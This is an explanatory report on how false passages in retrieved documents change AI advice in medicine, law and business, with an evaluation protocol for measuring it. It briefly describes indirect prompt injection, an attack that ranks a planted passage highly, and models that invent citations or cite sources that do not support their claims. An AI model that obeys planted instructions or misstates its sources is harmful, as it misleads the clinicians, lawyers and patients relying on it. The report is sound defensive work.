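# Poisoned Context Documents and the Advice of AI Models in Medicine, Law and Business

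## How a false document changes a model's advice

AI models now advise clinicians, lawyers and companies, and much of that advice relies on text supplied with the question, such as a patient's record, a court ruling, a contract or a web page. A *poisoned context document* is any such text that contains a falsehood that could change the advice. Someone may have planted the falsehood, or it may be an honest mistake. Either way, the danger is that the model repeats it in fluent prose and a person acts on it.

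### What a model reads before it answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of writing sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters. The model's *parametric knowledge* is the facts it can produce from these parameters alone, and it stops growing when training ends. Any other information must come from the *context*, which is all the text the model receives for one task: the application developer's instructions, the user's question, records, retrieved passages and results from other software.

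Those last results are *tool outputs*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines a tool as a program that the model can call for a specific task, such as fetching a web page or running code. The model writes a request, the application runs the program, and the reply joins the conversation before the model runs again. An *agent* is software that repeats this loop. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as prompting a model, acting on the output and feeding the results back in as further context. An agent preparing advice on a merger might read thirty documents that no person chose, and a wrong figure in the third can affect what it looks up next.

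*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) is a common way to connect a model to a large document collection, or *corpus*. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the raw sources to the delivered answer. Long before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into *passages*, often a few paragraphs long, and a separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

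When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system scores each passage by how closely the two vectors align. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it keeps the score between −1 and 1. The system sorts the passages by score, sometimes reorders the top ones with a slower, more accurate ranking model, and keeps the first k, say five or ten. It puts these in the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer.

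Xu and colleagues credit RAG with more factual answers, easier updating and the chance to trace an answer to its source. But RAG scores a passage by how closely its subject matches the question, not by whether it is true, so a false passage can score well.

### False statements, hidden commands and honest mistakes

A document can contain two kinds of bad text. A *false assertion* is a wrong statement of fact, such as a record that lists no allergies for a patient who has one. An *embedded instruction* is a command addressed to the model, such as a note on a web page that any visiting model should add a certain link to its reply. Security writers also call this indirect prompt injection. It works because, as NIST points out, data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Poisoned training data differs from both because it corrupts the model's parameters and needs no document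 in the context.

The literature does not draw this boundary clearly. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's documents as indirect prompt injection, because both attacks rely on control over something the model will read. But the difference matters a great deal to a defender. OpenAI tells its models to treat any instruction inside quoted text, file attachments or tool outputs as information, with no authority by default. A model that follows this rule will disregard the web page's request for a link. The rule does not protect against the missing allergy, because the omission is not an instruction and the model already treats the document as information.

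Many falsehoods enter documents without an attacker. Clinicians copy old entries forward, companies leave outdated policies on the shared drive, and models now write part of the record. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 drafted discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits, and 42% of the summaries contained invented material, including specialist follow-ups that nobody had arranged. GPT-4 is an old model and current ones do better on most tasks, but once a clinician files a summary with invented material, the next model still reads it as the patient's history.

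### From a discharge note to a piece of advice

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, took real discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each to see whether models would catch it. One altered note told patients with bleeding from esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models accepted the line as ordinary medical guidance, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*.

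The line is wrong but doesn't look absurd, and it resembles an old medical treatment. *Milk-Alkali Syndrome in the Context of Pulmonary Tuberculosis* recounts that in 1915 the physician Bertram Sippy began treating peptic ulcers with hourly milk or cream and alkaline powders. Acid-suppressing drugs have since replaced his treatment. According to *Proton Pump Inhibitors and the Gut Microbiota*, one class of these drugs, the proton pump inhibitors, is now the first-line drug treatment when acid reflux has eroded the gullet. The milk itself is probably less harmful than the delay it may cause, because a bleeding patient who soothes the pain at home may put off going back to the hospital.

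In the experiment, the models received the note directly. In a hospital that uses RAG, the system would have to retrieve the false note before the model received it. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant what this patient can take for burning in the chest. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example uses invented vectors with two numbers each and a length of 1, so the score is q · d. The question's vector, q, is (0.8, 0.6).

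- The altered passage from the discharge note, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.
- A passage on acid-suppressing drugs from the hospital's guideline, at (0.96, 0.28), scores about 0.77 + 0.17 = 0.94.
- A passage on visitor parking, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

If the system keeps only the top passage, the model receives only the altered note. If it keeps two, the model receives a general guideline and a specific recommendation for this patient, and the specific one may well look like the better answer. The software may also have separated the passage from the header that gives the note's author and date. The model replies that cold milk can ease the symptoms. A careful nurse might then check the discharge note and find the same sentence there.

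### Why models go along with the text

One reason models follow false documents is that developers tell them to rely on the text supplied. LlamaIndex and LangChain are two widely used software libraries for building RAG systems. The default prompt in LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* reads: "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, answer the query." LangChain's *DEFAULT_TEXT_QA_PROMPT_TMPL* has nearly the same wording. The LlamaIndex version for chat models also tells the model never to refer to the context directly in its answer, which removes a cue that might have led the reader to check the source.

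A small demonstration on the same LlamaIndex page shows the effect. The corpus held one essay by the investor Paul Graham, and the developer asked who Joe Biden was. Under the default prompt, the model (GPT-4o mini) replied that the provided information had no details about Biden, although its parameters clearly held some. When the developer changed the prompt to allow the model's own knowledge, it wrote a full biography that described Biden as still president.

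Another reason for a model to defer to documents is that they are often newer than its training data. A model that relied on its memory instead would keep citing repealed statutes, recommending withdrawn drugs and naming former presidents as current ones. Developers build RAG systems largely to prevent this.

A model also cannot authenticate a document by reading it. A genuine note and a forged one both arrive as tokens. The application can label a message as coming from the user or from a tool, but the label identifies only the channel, not who wrote the words. An altered discharge note comes out of the hospital's record system with the same label as an intact one. Their *provenance*, the record of where a document came from, who changed it and when, would distinguish them, but this record usually stays in a database that the model has no access to.

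The evidence on how strongly models defer to their context has shifted. Researchers study this through knowledge conflicts, in which the context contradicts what the model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example, a factual question preceded by the statement that the capital of France is London. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) summarizes two earlier results. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models tended to answer from their training. Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that this tendency came from crude tests that swapped one name for another, and that strong models readily adopted contrary evidence when it was coherent and convincing. This makes poisoned documents more worrying, because competent forgers and mistaken clinicians both write coherent text.

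Later measurements mostly agree. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with only false passages on questions they could otherwise answer. Each abandoned its correct answer in about 57% of cases, and both stated wrong answers more confidently as the share of misleading text grew. Telling a model to ignore the context does not fully work. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicting passages still lowered accuracy on tasks that required only the model's own knowledge, though less so when the passages were implausible.

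Some newer models don't always defer to the documents they are given. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested scientific question answering and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, given noisy search results, answered mostly from training while citing documents that did not support their claims. But a model that relies on its training when search results are useless may still accept a clear, on-topic falsehood.

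### When deferring is right

A model should usually rely on the document it is given. Training can't supply a patient's latest potassium level, the notice period in a particular lease or last quarter's cash flow. Even for general facts, a guideline revised last month should override the old version the model learned in training. A model that rejected every document would be useless for this work, so a fair test must also count rejecting a true document as an error. The *over-rejection rate* is the share of trials with a true document in which the model rejects it.

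The cold-milk line conflicts with general medical knowledge, so a model could in principle notice that it is false. The forgery would be harder to detect if the forger had changed the patient's potassium level from one plausible value to another, because nothing in the model's training would contradict the new value. Only another document, or a person who knows the patient, could expose the change.

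### Putting a number on the risk

A false document does harm only if it gets through several steps, and the risk for one question is the product of four chances:

risk per question = chance that a relevant falsehood is in the corpus × chance that the system retrieves it × chance that the model adopts it × chance that the reader misses it

Each chance applies only if the previous step has happened. The third corresponds to the *adoption rate*, the share of trials in which the advice repeats or relies on the planted falsehood. The table shows the calculation for 10,000 questions. The 46% comes from the experiment with altered discharge notes, and the other three inputs are invented for illustration.

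| Step | Chance | Questions still affected, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant falsehood is in the corpus | 0.5% | 50 |
| The system retrieves it | 60% | 30 |
| The model adopts it | 46% | 13.8 |
| The reader misses it | 50% | 6.9 |

Readers would miss bad advice in about 7 of every 10,000 answers, or about seven times a day at a hospital whose staff ask 10,000 questions a day.

Even the one measured input is only a proxy for how models behave when giving advice. The physician Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in a discharge note, compared with 8.9% for misinformation from Reddit. Using 8.9% in the calculation lowers the risk to about 1.3 in 10,000. The models also had a narrower task than giving advice. According to Science-Based Medicine, they were given a text and had to judge whether it contained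 misinformation. A model summarizing a chart isn't prompted to look for errors, so it might pass on more of them.

The average also understates the risk from targeted attacks. Someone who plants a document to corrupt the answer to one question raises the first chance to 100% for that question. The attacker can also raise the second, the chance of retrieval, by writing the passage to rank highly, as in the PoisonedRAG attack. If the chance of retrieval is 95% and the other two inputs are unchanged, the risk for that question is 0.95 × 0.46 × 0.5, or about 22%.

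Each defense acts mainly on one of the four factors. Screening documents on entry lowers the first, as does provenance tracking when it helps staff find and remove bad documents sooner. Filtering the search results lowers the second. A *skeptical prompt*, an added instruction warning the model that supplied information may be wrong, is meant to lower the third, and checking the finished answer is meant to lower the fourth. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. An entry screen with a *recall* of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of the bad documents, would cut the first factor from 0.5% to 0.1% and the whole risk from 6.9 to about 1.4 in 10,000. This calculation leaves out the screen's *false-positive rate*, the share of good documents it wrongly flags. When nearly every document in the corpus is good, a screen with even a low false-positive rate can remove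 more good documents than bad ones.

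## Finding where false text can enter and how common it already is

Anyone protecting an advice system needs a list of everything the model reads. A good way to build one is to save the full context behind fifty or so recent answers and trace each piece of text to the system that supplied it. This works better than relying on a design diagram, which can miss data connections that developers add later and documents that agents select themselves.

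For each source, the defender then needs to know who can write to it, who checks what they write, how long an error lasts and what an attacker could gain. The table gives typical answers, which each hospital or firm will need to correct. Stored memory, in the last row, means notes that an assistant saves from one conversation and loads into later ones.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who checks it | How long an error lasts | What an attacker would gain |
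|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Clinicians, clerks, AI scribes | The clinician who signs; some patients | Years, through copying | A wrong drug or diagnosis for one patient |
| Guideline and literature libraries | Researchers, medical societies, the librarian who loads the files | Peer reviewers and editors | Until someone replaces the local copy | The same bad advice for every patient with a condition |
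| Case-law databases | Judges, and lawyers who draft orders for them | Appeal courts, the publisher's editors | Days to more than a year | A false rule with a court's authority behind it |
| Shared drives | Almost any employee | Usually nobody after upload | Often years | Control over answers about policy or prices |
| Documents from the other party | The other party | The reader's own lawyers or accountants | The length of the deal or dispute | Better terms, or a payment |
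| Web pages | Anyone | The site's owner, if anyone | Until the page changes, longer in saved copies | Influence over many organizations at once |
| Databases | Staff with editing rights, connected software | Rules that reject impossible values but pass plausible ones | Until someone reconciles the data | A wrong number that looks like a measurement |
| Other agents' output | The agent, and whoever wrote what it read | Usually nobody | One task, or longer if the application saves it | A falsehood with no visible source |
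| Stored memory | The assistant, from earlier conversations | The user, if the application shows it | Until someone deletes it | Influence over every later answer |

People other than a source's owner can often write to it. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the insiders whose ordinary jobs let them add health data. They estimate that hospitals would commonly take six to twelve months to notice deliberate tampering. This is an educated guess based on hypothetical scenarios, mostly about poisoned training data.

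Text also moves from one source to another. When a paralegal saves the other side's draft contract to the firm's shared drive, the other side has in effect written to the drive. When an agent summarizes a web page and the application keeps the summary as memory, the page's owner has in effect written to the memory, and the summary may no longer mention the page. The list of writers for each source should therefore include anyone whose text can end up in it.

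### Mistakes in health records

Most false text in a hospital's records was probably not put there by an attacker. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients who could read their doctors' notes online. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of that group thought it was serious. Patients can be wrong about mistakes, but they also notice some that nobody else would, such as a note about a different person. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about four in ten respondents who had found an error or omission did nothing about it.

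Copying then spreads mistakes through medical records. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analyzed 104 million notes from one US health system. It counted text as duplicate if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that measure, 50.1% of the words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in those from 2020. Nearly half of the duplicate text came from a note by a different author.

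Most copied text is presumably true when first written, but correcting the original leaves the copies unchanged. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that an error can spread until nobody can correct it. In RAG, identical passages also get identical similarity scores, so several copies of one wrong sentence can fill most of the search results and push out the note that corrects it.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, examined how often copied text was wrong in notes that trainee doctors wrote in one US intensive care unit in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes with laboratory results, orders and the log of drugs given. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. One note still contained a copied line about stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, after the team had restarted it.

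Of the 521 errors, 320 were omissions. The other 201 were statements that were wrong or out of date, a little more than one per note. One reviewer counted these errors in a unit where patients' conditions change by the hour, and an outpatient clinic's notes would probably have fewer. Still, the earlier risk calculation assumed that a relevant falsehood exists for 0.5% of questions, which is probably much too low for questions about an intensive care patient's current treatment.

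### Invented references and outdated guidance

A library of peer-reviewed medical literature is for the most part cleaner than other sources, but it now contains references to papers that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a library of journal articles. Some references failed to match a real title even before language models came into wide use, because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier level as invented.

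By August 2025, the share of references that were invented was 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a server for working papers in law and the social sciences. All four collections together had an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. These were spread thinly over many papers, so removing a few bad papers would not solve the problem. Journals caught few of them. When biology preprints were later published, 85.3% of their invented references remained. An invented reference is less dangerous than a wrong dose, and the claim beside it may be true, but neither a reader nor a model can check that claim against a source that doesn't exist.

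Retracted papers and superseded guidelines are harder to spot because the text was once legitimate. A journal can mark a retraction on its website, but the mark doesn't appear on a PDF that a hospital downloaded two years earlier. An old guideline uses the same vocabulary as its replacement, so it scores about as well in a search. The share of these documents in a library depends mostly on how often somebody updates the collection, so a local count is more useful than a published average. A librarian can check the papers' identifiers against the public Retraction Watch database and compare each guideline's date with that of the current version on the issuing society's site.

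### Invented cases in filings and judgments

The problem is better counted in law, where Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. With a few exceptions, he includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

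National counts overlap with this one. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. Law360 Canada found 111 Canadian decisions between 2024 and March 10, 2026 that flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases.

The numbers have started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models and tools. In June, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) still described such filings as growing steadily. The latest figures may rise as late decisions come in, but three quarters of decline look like a real change.

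They may also reflect a change in the kind of error. Hicks points out that models can cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, and that even the strongest models sometimes rely on a decision that another court has set aside. A lookup tool will find both cases without flagging either error. Every count here also leaves out filings whose errors nobody noticed. This matters to a firm whose system searches court filings as well as judgments, because those filings carry no warning.

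Judgments contain invented cases too, sometimes because a court reprints one to condemn it. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* and attached to the ruling a copy of one fake opinion, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that Westlaw and Lexis, the two major US legal research services, at first loaded the fake opinion as ordinary text with working links. Within days both had replaced it with an image.

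Both services now put a warning at the top of decisions that discuss such citations. On June 5, 2026, Lexis had 889 of these decisions and Westlaw had 797. The warnings seem to work for human readers, since only one other court has cited the fake opinion from *Mata*, and it did so while disciplining a lawyer. A RAG system could easily drop the warning by giving the model only the passage that contains the invented citation.

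Some courts have themselves relied on invented cases. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, describes a Georgia divorce case in which the trial court's order rested on two fictitious cases. It explains that judges in many US state courts commonly have a lawyer draft the order they will sign.

Another example is the murder case of Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence and asked a Georgia court for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to draft the order denying her request and didn't verify the citations, and the court issued it. In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026), writing for the Georgia Supreme Court, vacated the order because it contained numerous citations that were fictitious or didn't support the point. The trial court must write the new order itself, without using drafts from either side's lawyers. Five weeks later, a Georgia appeals court found that another order drafted by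 a lawyer relied on at least one invented case, according to Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*.

A judge's own staff can make the same mistake. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a federal restraining order from July 2025 that named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. By the judge's account, a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which was then docketed by mistake. The corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist. The state's lawyers pointed out errors in the original order within two days, and a news outlet questioned the nonexistent case the same month, but the appeals court did not rule until October 2026. All of these cases reached an appeals court, and nobody knows how many similar orders stand in cases that neither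 side appealed.

### How AI-written notes return to the record

The same thing can happen in a hospital, where there is no appeal court to catch it. Many clinicians now use an *AI scribe*, a program that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The clinician edits and signs the draft but may miss an error, and a colleague may copy part of the note into the next day's. At discharge, another model summarizes the whole record, and the hospital files the summary. If the summary repeats the error, the next model to read the record will find it in both places, and the note and the summary can look like independent support for each other.

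Several groups have measured how often AI-drafted clinical notes are wrong. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and evaluated 356 of its drafts. They found invented material in 11.5% and accidental omissions in 18%. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. Only 1.47% of the sentences contained something invented, but 84 of the inventions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, or about one for every five notes.

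Results varied widely between the setups behind that average. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 combinations of prompt and workflow on 25 consultations each. One combination produced a single serious invention, and another produced 25.

Some of the errors AI scribes make are worrying. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on simulated medication histories. The scribe got only 2% of 2,160 items wrong, but in one of those errors it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists caught a draft that advised continuing chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer treatment. A scribe can also accurately record a false statement. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes of simulated English and Spanish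 visits.

It isn't clear that AI scribes make the record worse overall. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that notes by humans average at least one error and four omissions. But when the Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians on recordings of standardized visits, the scribes' notes were consistently of lower quality, according to *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*. Clinicians might do worse than they did in this test when they write notes at the end of a full day.

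*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) reports the most direct test of the loop. The researchers started with the records of 300 patients from before AI scribes existed. For each test, they had a model reword one passage, then made a second version of the passage that also raised, as an open possibility, a diagnosis absent from the record. A different model read the record with each version and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. The researchers counted the added diagnosis as carried over only if it appeared in the second summary and not in the first, which excluded diagnoses the model would have suggested anyway.

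The main model carried over into its summaries 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's primary illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Five other models carried over 5.8% to 31.2% of the first kind and 2.5% to 23.9% of the second. The summaries almost always kept the tentative wording, but a tentative diagnosis can still lead to tests. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. Standard quality scores for the summaries did not detectably change, so a hospital that tracks only those scores would miss the problem.

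These rates are for a single reading. If five later summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of picking up the diagnosis, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.754⁵, or about 76%. Readings of the same note aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. Liu and colleagues did not test repeated rounds.

In a test of what happens when AI summaries pile up in a record, the rated accuracy of the final summary fell by 0.47 points on a five-point scale when AI summaries made up half the text, compared with the same amount of copied human text. The effect was small, about half the normal variation between two runs. Human notes that a model had only reworded caused no measurable loss, so the loss came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

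### Ranking the sources

No one can check every source with equal care, so the inventory needs a ranking. A simple method is to score each source from 1 to 3 on three questions and multiply the scores.

- *Ease of writing:* 3 if outsiders can write to it, 2 if any employee or the organization's own software can, 1 if only a court, publisher or administrator can.
- *Likelihood of retrieval:* 3 if it appears in more than half of the saved contexts, 2 if it appears in 10% to 50%, 1 if it appears in fewer.
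- *Severity of harm:* 3 if a falsehood could lose a case or a client's money, 2 if it would cause substantial extra work, 1 if it would be a minor embarrassment.

Take an imaginary firm of twelve lawyers whose assistant drafts motions and reviews contracts.

| Source | Ease | Retrieval | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's old briefs and memos | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Documents from the other party | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
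| The assistant's stored memory | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Case-law database | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Web pages | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Billing database | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The scores only rank the sources, so a score of 18 does not mean twice the risk of a 9. They also depend on how the system is set up. If the firm let the assistant search the web for every question, the score for web pages would rise from 6 to 18.

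I would break the tie at the top in favor of the old briefs.

Lawyers read the other side's documents with suspicion but tend to trust their own firm's work. An old brief may contain an invented citation that no court noticed, and the brief will stay on the firm's drive long after the dispute is over.

The firm can then estimate the share of its old briefs that contain an invented case by drawing 100 at random and looking up every citation. If four contain one, the best estimate is 4%. If none does, the true share could still be about 3%, because a collection with 3% bad briefs would produce a clean sample of 100 about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Sampling from the briefs that the assistant has retrieved would be better still, since those are the ones that affect its answers.

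## Testing how often a system repeats a planted falsehood

The test measures how often the assistant repeats a falsehood from the source that the ranking puts first. The tester chooses plausible falsehoods, grades the harm each could do, plants them in realistic documents, runs the trials, scores the answers and works out how far chance could explain the result. The tester should clear stored memory between trials and use a separate copy of the system, because a planted falsehood that reached the live corpus could mislead real users.

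### Choosing and planting the falsehoods

The best falsehoods to plant are mistakes the organization has already found in its own files, such as a discontinued drug listed as current or an old brief that misstates a filing deadline. Each false document needs an accurate version that differs only in that fact, so that length, style or source can't explain a difference in the answers. People who would act on the advice should grade each falsehood as minor, moderate or severe before anyone sees the results.

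Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, show how to check that planted falsehoods are realistic. They had a model write medical falsehoods into patient conversations and questions about case reports, and 60 physicians reviewed the items. For each item, one physician judged whether the text read naturally, whether the claim was definitely false, whether it fitted the surrounding text and whether the scoring instructions matched it. A second physician verified those judgments. Fit matters because a model can spot a document that contradicts itself without knowing any medicine. Two clinicians or lawyers could apply the same checks to a few hundred items.

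The way a false document is written can greatly change the result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models health questions with one document each. GPT-5 answered correctly 43.4% of the time when the document was a misleading web page written by people, but only 2.6% of the time when a model had written the document from scratch to support the wrong answer. A test should therefore include several kinds of false document and report each separately, since an attacker will use whichever kind works best.

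### Running each question four ways

The tester asks every question under four conditions, which researchers call arms, as in a drug trial.

| Arm | What the model receives | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| No document | The question alone | How often the model gives the wrong advice anyway |
| True document | The question and the correct twin | Whether the model uses good information or dismisses it |
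| False document | The question and the altered twin | How often the falsehood gets into the advice |
| Both documents | The question and both twins, in random order | Whether a correct source protects the answer |

Everything else should stay the same across the arms and match the live system, including the model version, the developer's prompt and the wording of the question. Wording alone can change accuracy substantially. Without any document, GPT-5's accuracy in the Amirshahi test fell from 81.6% on neutral questions to 66.7% on questions that presupposed the wrong answer. The tester should also put the documents directly into the context instead of having the system search for them, because the adoption rate concerns falsehoods that the system has already retrieved.

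The same experiment shows why the first arm, which has no document, is needed. GPT-5 was right 81.6% of the time with no document, 98.7% with a helpful one and 43.4% with a misleading one. Without the 81.6% baseline, a reader might blame the 43.4% on hard questions. The misleading documents appear to have lowered accuracy by about 38 percentage points from that baseline.

An alternative that takes less computation, used in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, is to ask each question without a document first, then add a poisoned document only for the questions the model gets right. But this excludes the questions the model can't answer alone, which are often the reason for supplying documents. It also attributes some errors to the document that the model would have made anyway on a second try.

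The true-document arm shows whether a model can tell true documents from false ones or simply rejects everything. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) paired flawed mechanics problems with valid twins. In one family of 18 pairs, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 17 of the flawed problems and Claude Opus 5 rejected nine. Neither model rejected any of the valid twins, so both were responding to the flaws.

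### Four rates to report

The tester measures the adoption rate in the false-document arm and the over-rejection rate in the true-document arm. Over-rejection can outweigh the benefit of a defense.

- The *flagging rate* is the share of false-document trials in which the answer warns that the planted statement is wrong or doubtful.
- The *attributable effect* is the adoption rate minus the share of no-document trials that give the same wrong advice.

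The adoption and flagging rates don't add up to 100%. An answer can question a dose and then recommend it anyway, which counts as both. An answer can also give the right advice without mentioning the error, which counts as neither. Such an answer protects the person who asked but leaves the false document in place for the next question.

Only wrong advice that matches the planted falsehood counts toward the attributable effect. If the planted record lists a patient's potassium as 4.1 when it is really 6.1, a model with no record should say that it doesn't know the value. If it declines to answer or guesses a number other than 4.1, it hasn't made the planted error.

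### Scoring the answers and checking the scorer

Running 300 questions in four arms produces 1,200 answers, so testers often use a model, called a *model judge*, to score them. The judge receives the question, the answer and a short rubric that identifies the falsehood and defines what counts as repeating it. It should not be told which arm the answer came from. It should also be a different model from the one under test, in case it scores its own errors leniently. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the model that wrote the falsehoods and the model that judged the answers were both among the six tested.

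A judge with a small error rate can badly distort a low adoption rate. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real adoptions it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of clean answers it passes. Suppose sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 98%, and 12 of 300 answers adopt the falsehood. The judge will catch about 11 of the 12 and wrongly count about 6 of the 288 clean answers as adoptions. The total is then about 17, which gives a measured rate of about 5.5% instead of 4%.

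Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.055 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 4%. The tester must estimate the sensitivity and specificity from answers that experts have labeled, and those estimates are uncertain. In one example with a weaker judge, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labels to narrow the corrected rate's 95% interval to under 10 percentage points, which is still far too wide for measuring a rate near 4%.

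When adoptions are rare, it is better to have experts read every answer the judge marks, along with a random sample of the rest. Two experts should score independently, without knowing the arm, the model or the judge's verdict. In an audit of orthodontic advice, *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026), an automatic rule flagged 53 answers for unsupported numbers. The two authors rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one, and found that only nine contained a wrong number.

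Comparing a judge with a second model is a weaker check than comparing it with experts, because two models can make the same mistake. Amirshahi and colleagues compared two models and reported agreement of 0.82 to 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. High agreement shows that the scoring is consistent, but experts might still disagree with both models.

A judge may also be more accurate on some models' answers than on others'. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying one model's correction to another could rank the worse model higher with high confidence. The experts should therefore label answers from every model and every arm. If the judge compares two answers, the tester should present each pair in both orders. In *Guideline‐augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency*, a judge favored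 whichever answer came second, even when both came from the same model under the same conditions.

### A worked example with 300 questions

Suppose a hospital tests its assistant on 300 questions, each paired with a document containing its own planted falsehood, and experts confirm the scores. The assistant gives the planted wrong advice 12 times with the document and twice without it.

| | Not wrong without a document | Wrong without a document |
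|---|---|---|
| Not wrong with the false document | 287 | 1 |
| Wrong with the false document | 11 | 1 |

The adoption rate is 12 of 300 trials, or 4%. The same wrong advice appears in 2 of the 300 trials without a document, or 0.7%, so the effect attributable to the document is about 3.3 percentage points.

To see whether chance could explain this difference, the tester can use *McNemar's test*, which looks only at the pairs whose two results differ. The other 288 pairs don't help, because the assistant did the same thing both times. If the document had no effect, each of the 12 differing pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 11 to 1, in either direction, is

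p = 2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² = 26/4,096 ≈ 0.006

The 1 is the number of ways to get a 12–0 split, the 12 is the number of ways to get 11–1, and doubling includes the same splits in the opposite direction. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about six times in a thousand, so the document very probably had an effect.

This is the exact version of the test, which is needed when few pairs differ. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email assistants, half of the comparisons on one dataset had 18 or fewer differing pairs. According to the study, a common alternative, resampling all the questions, makes such results look more certain than they are. The software library *evalci* (2026) switches to the exact calculation when fewer than 25 pairs differ.

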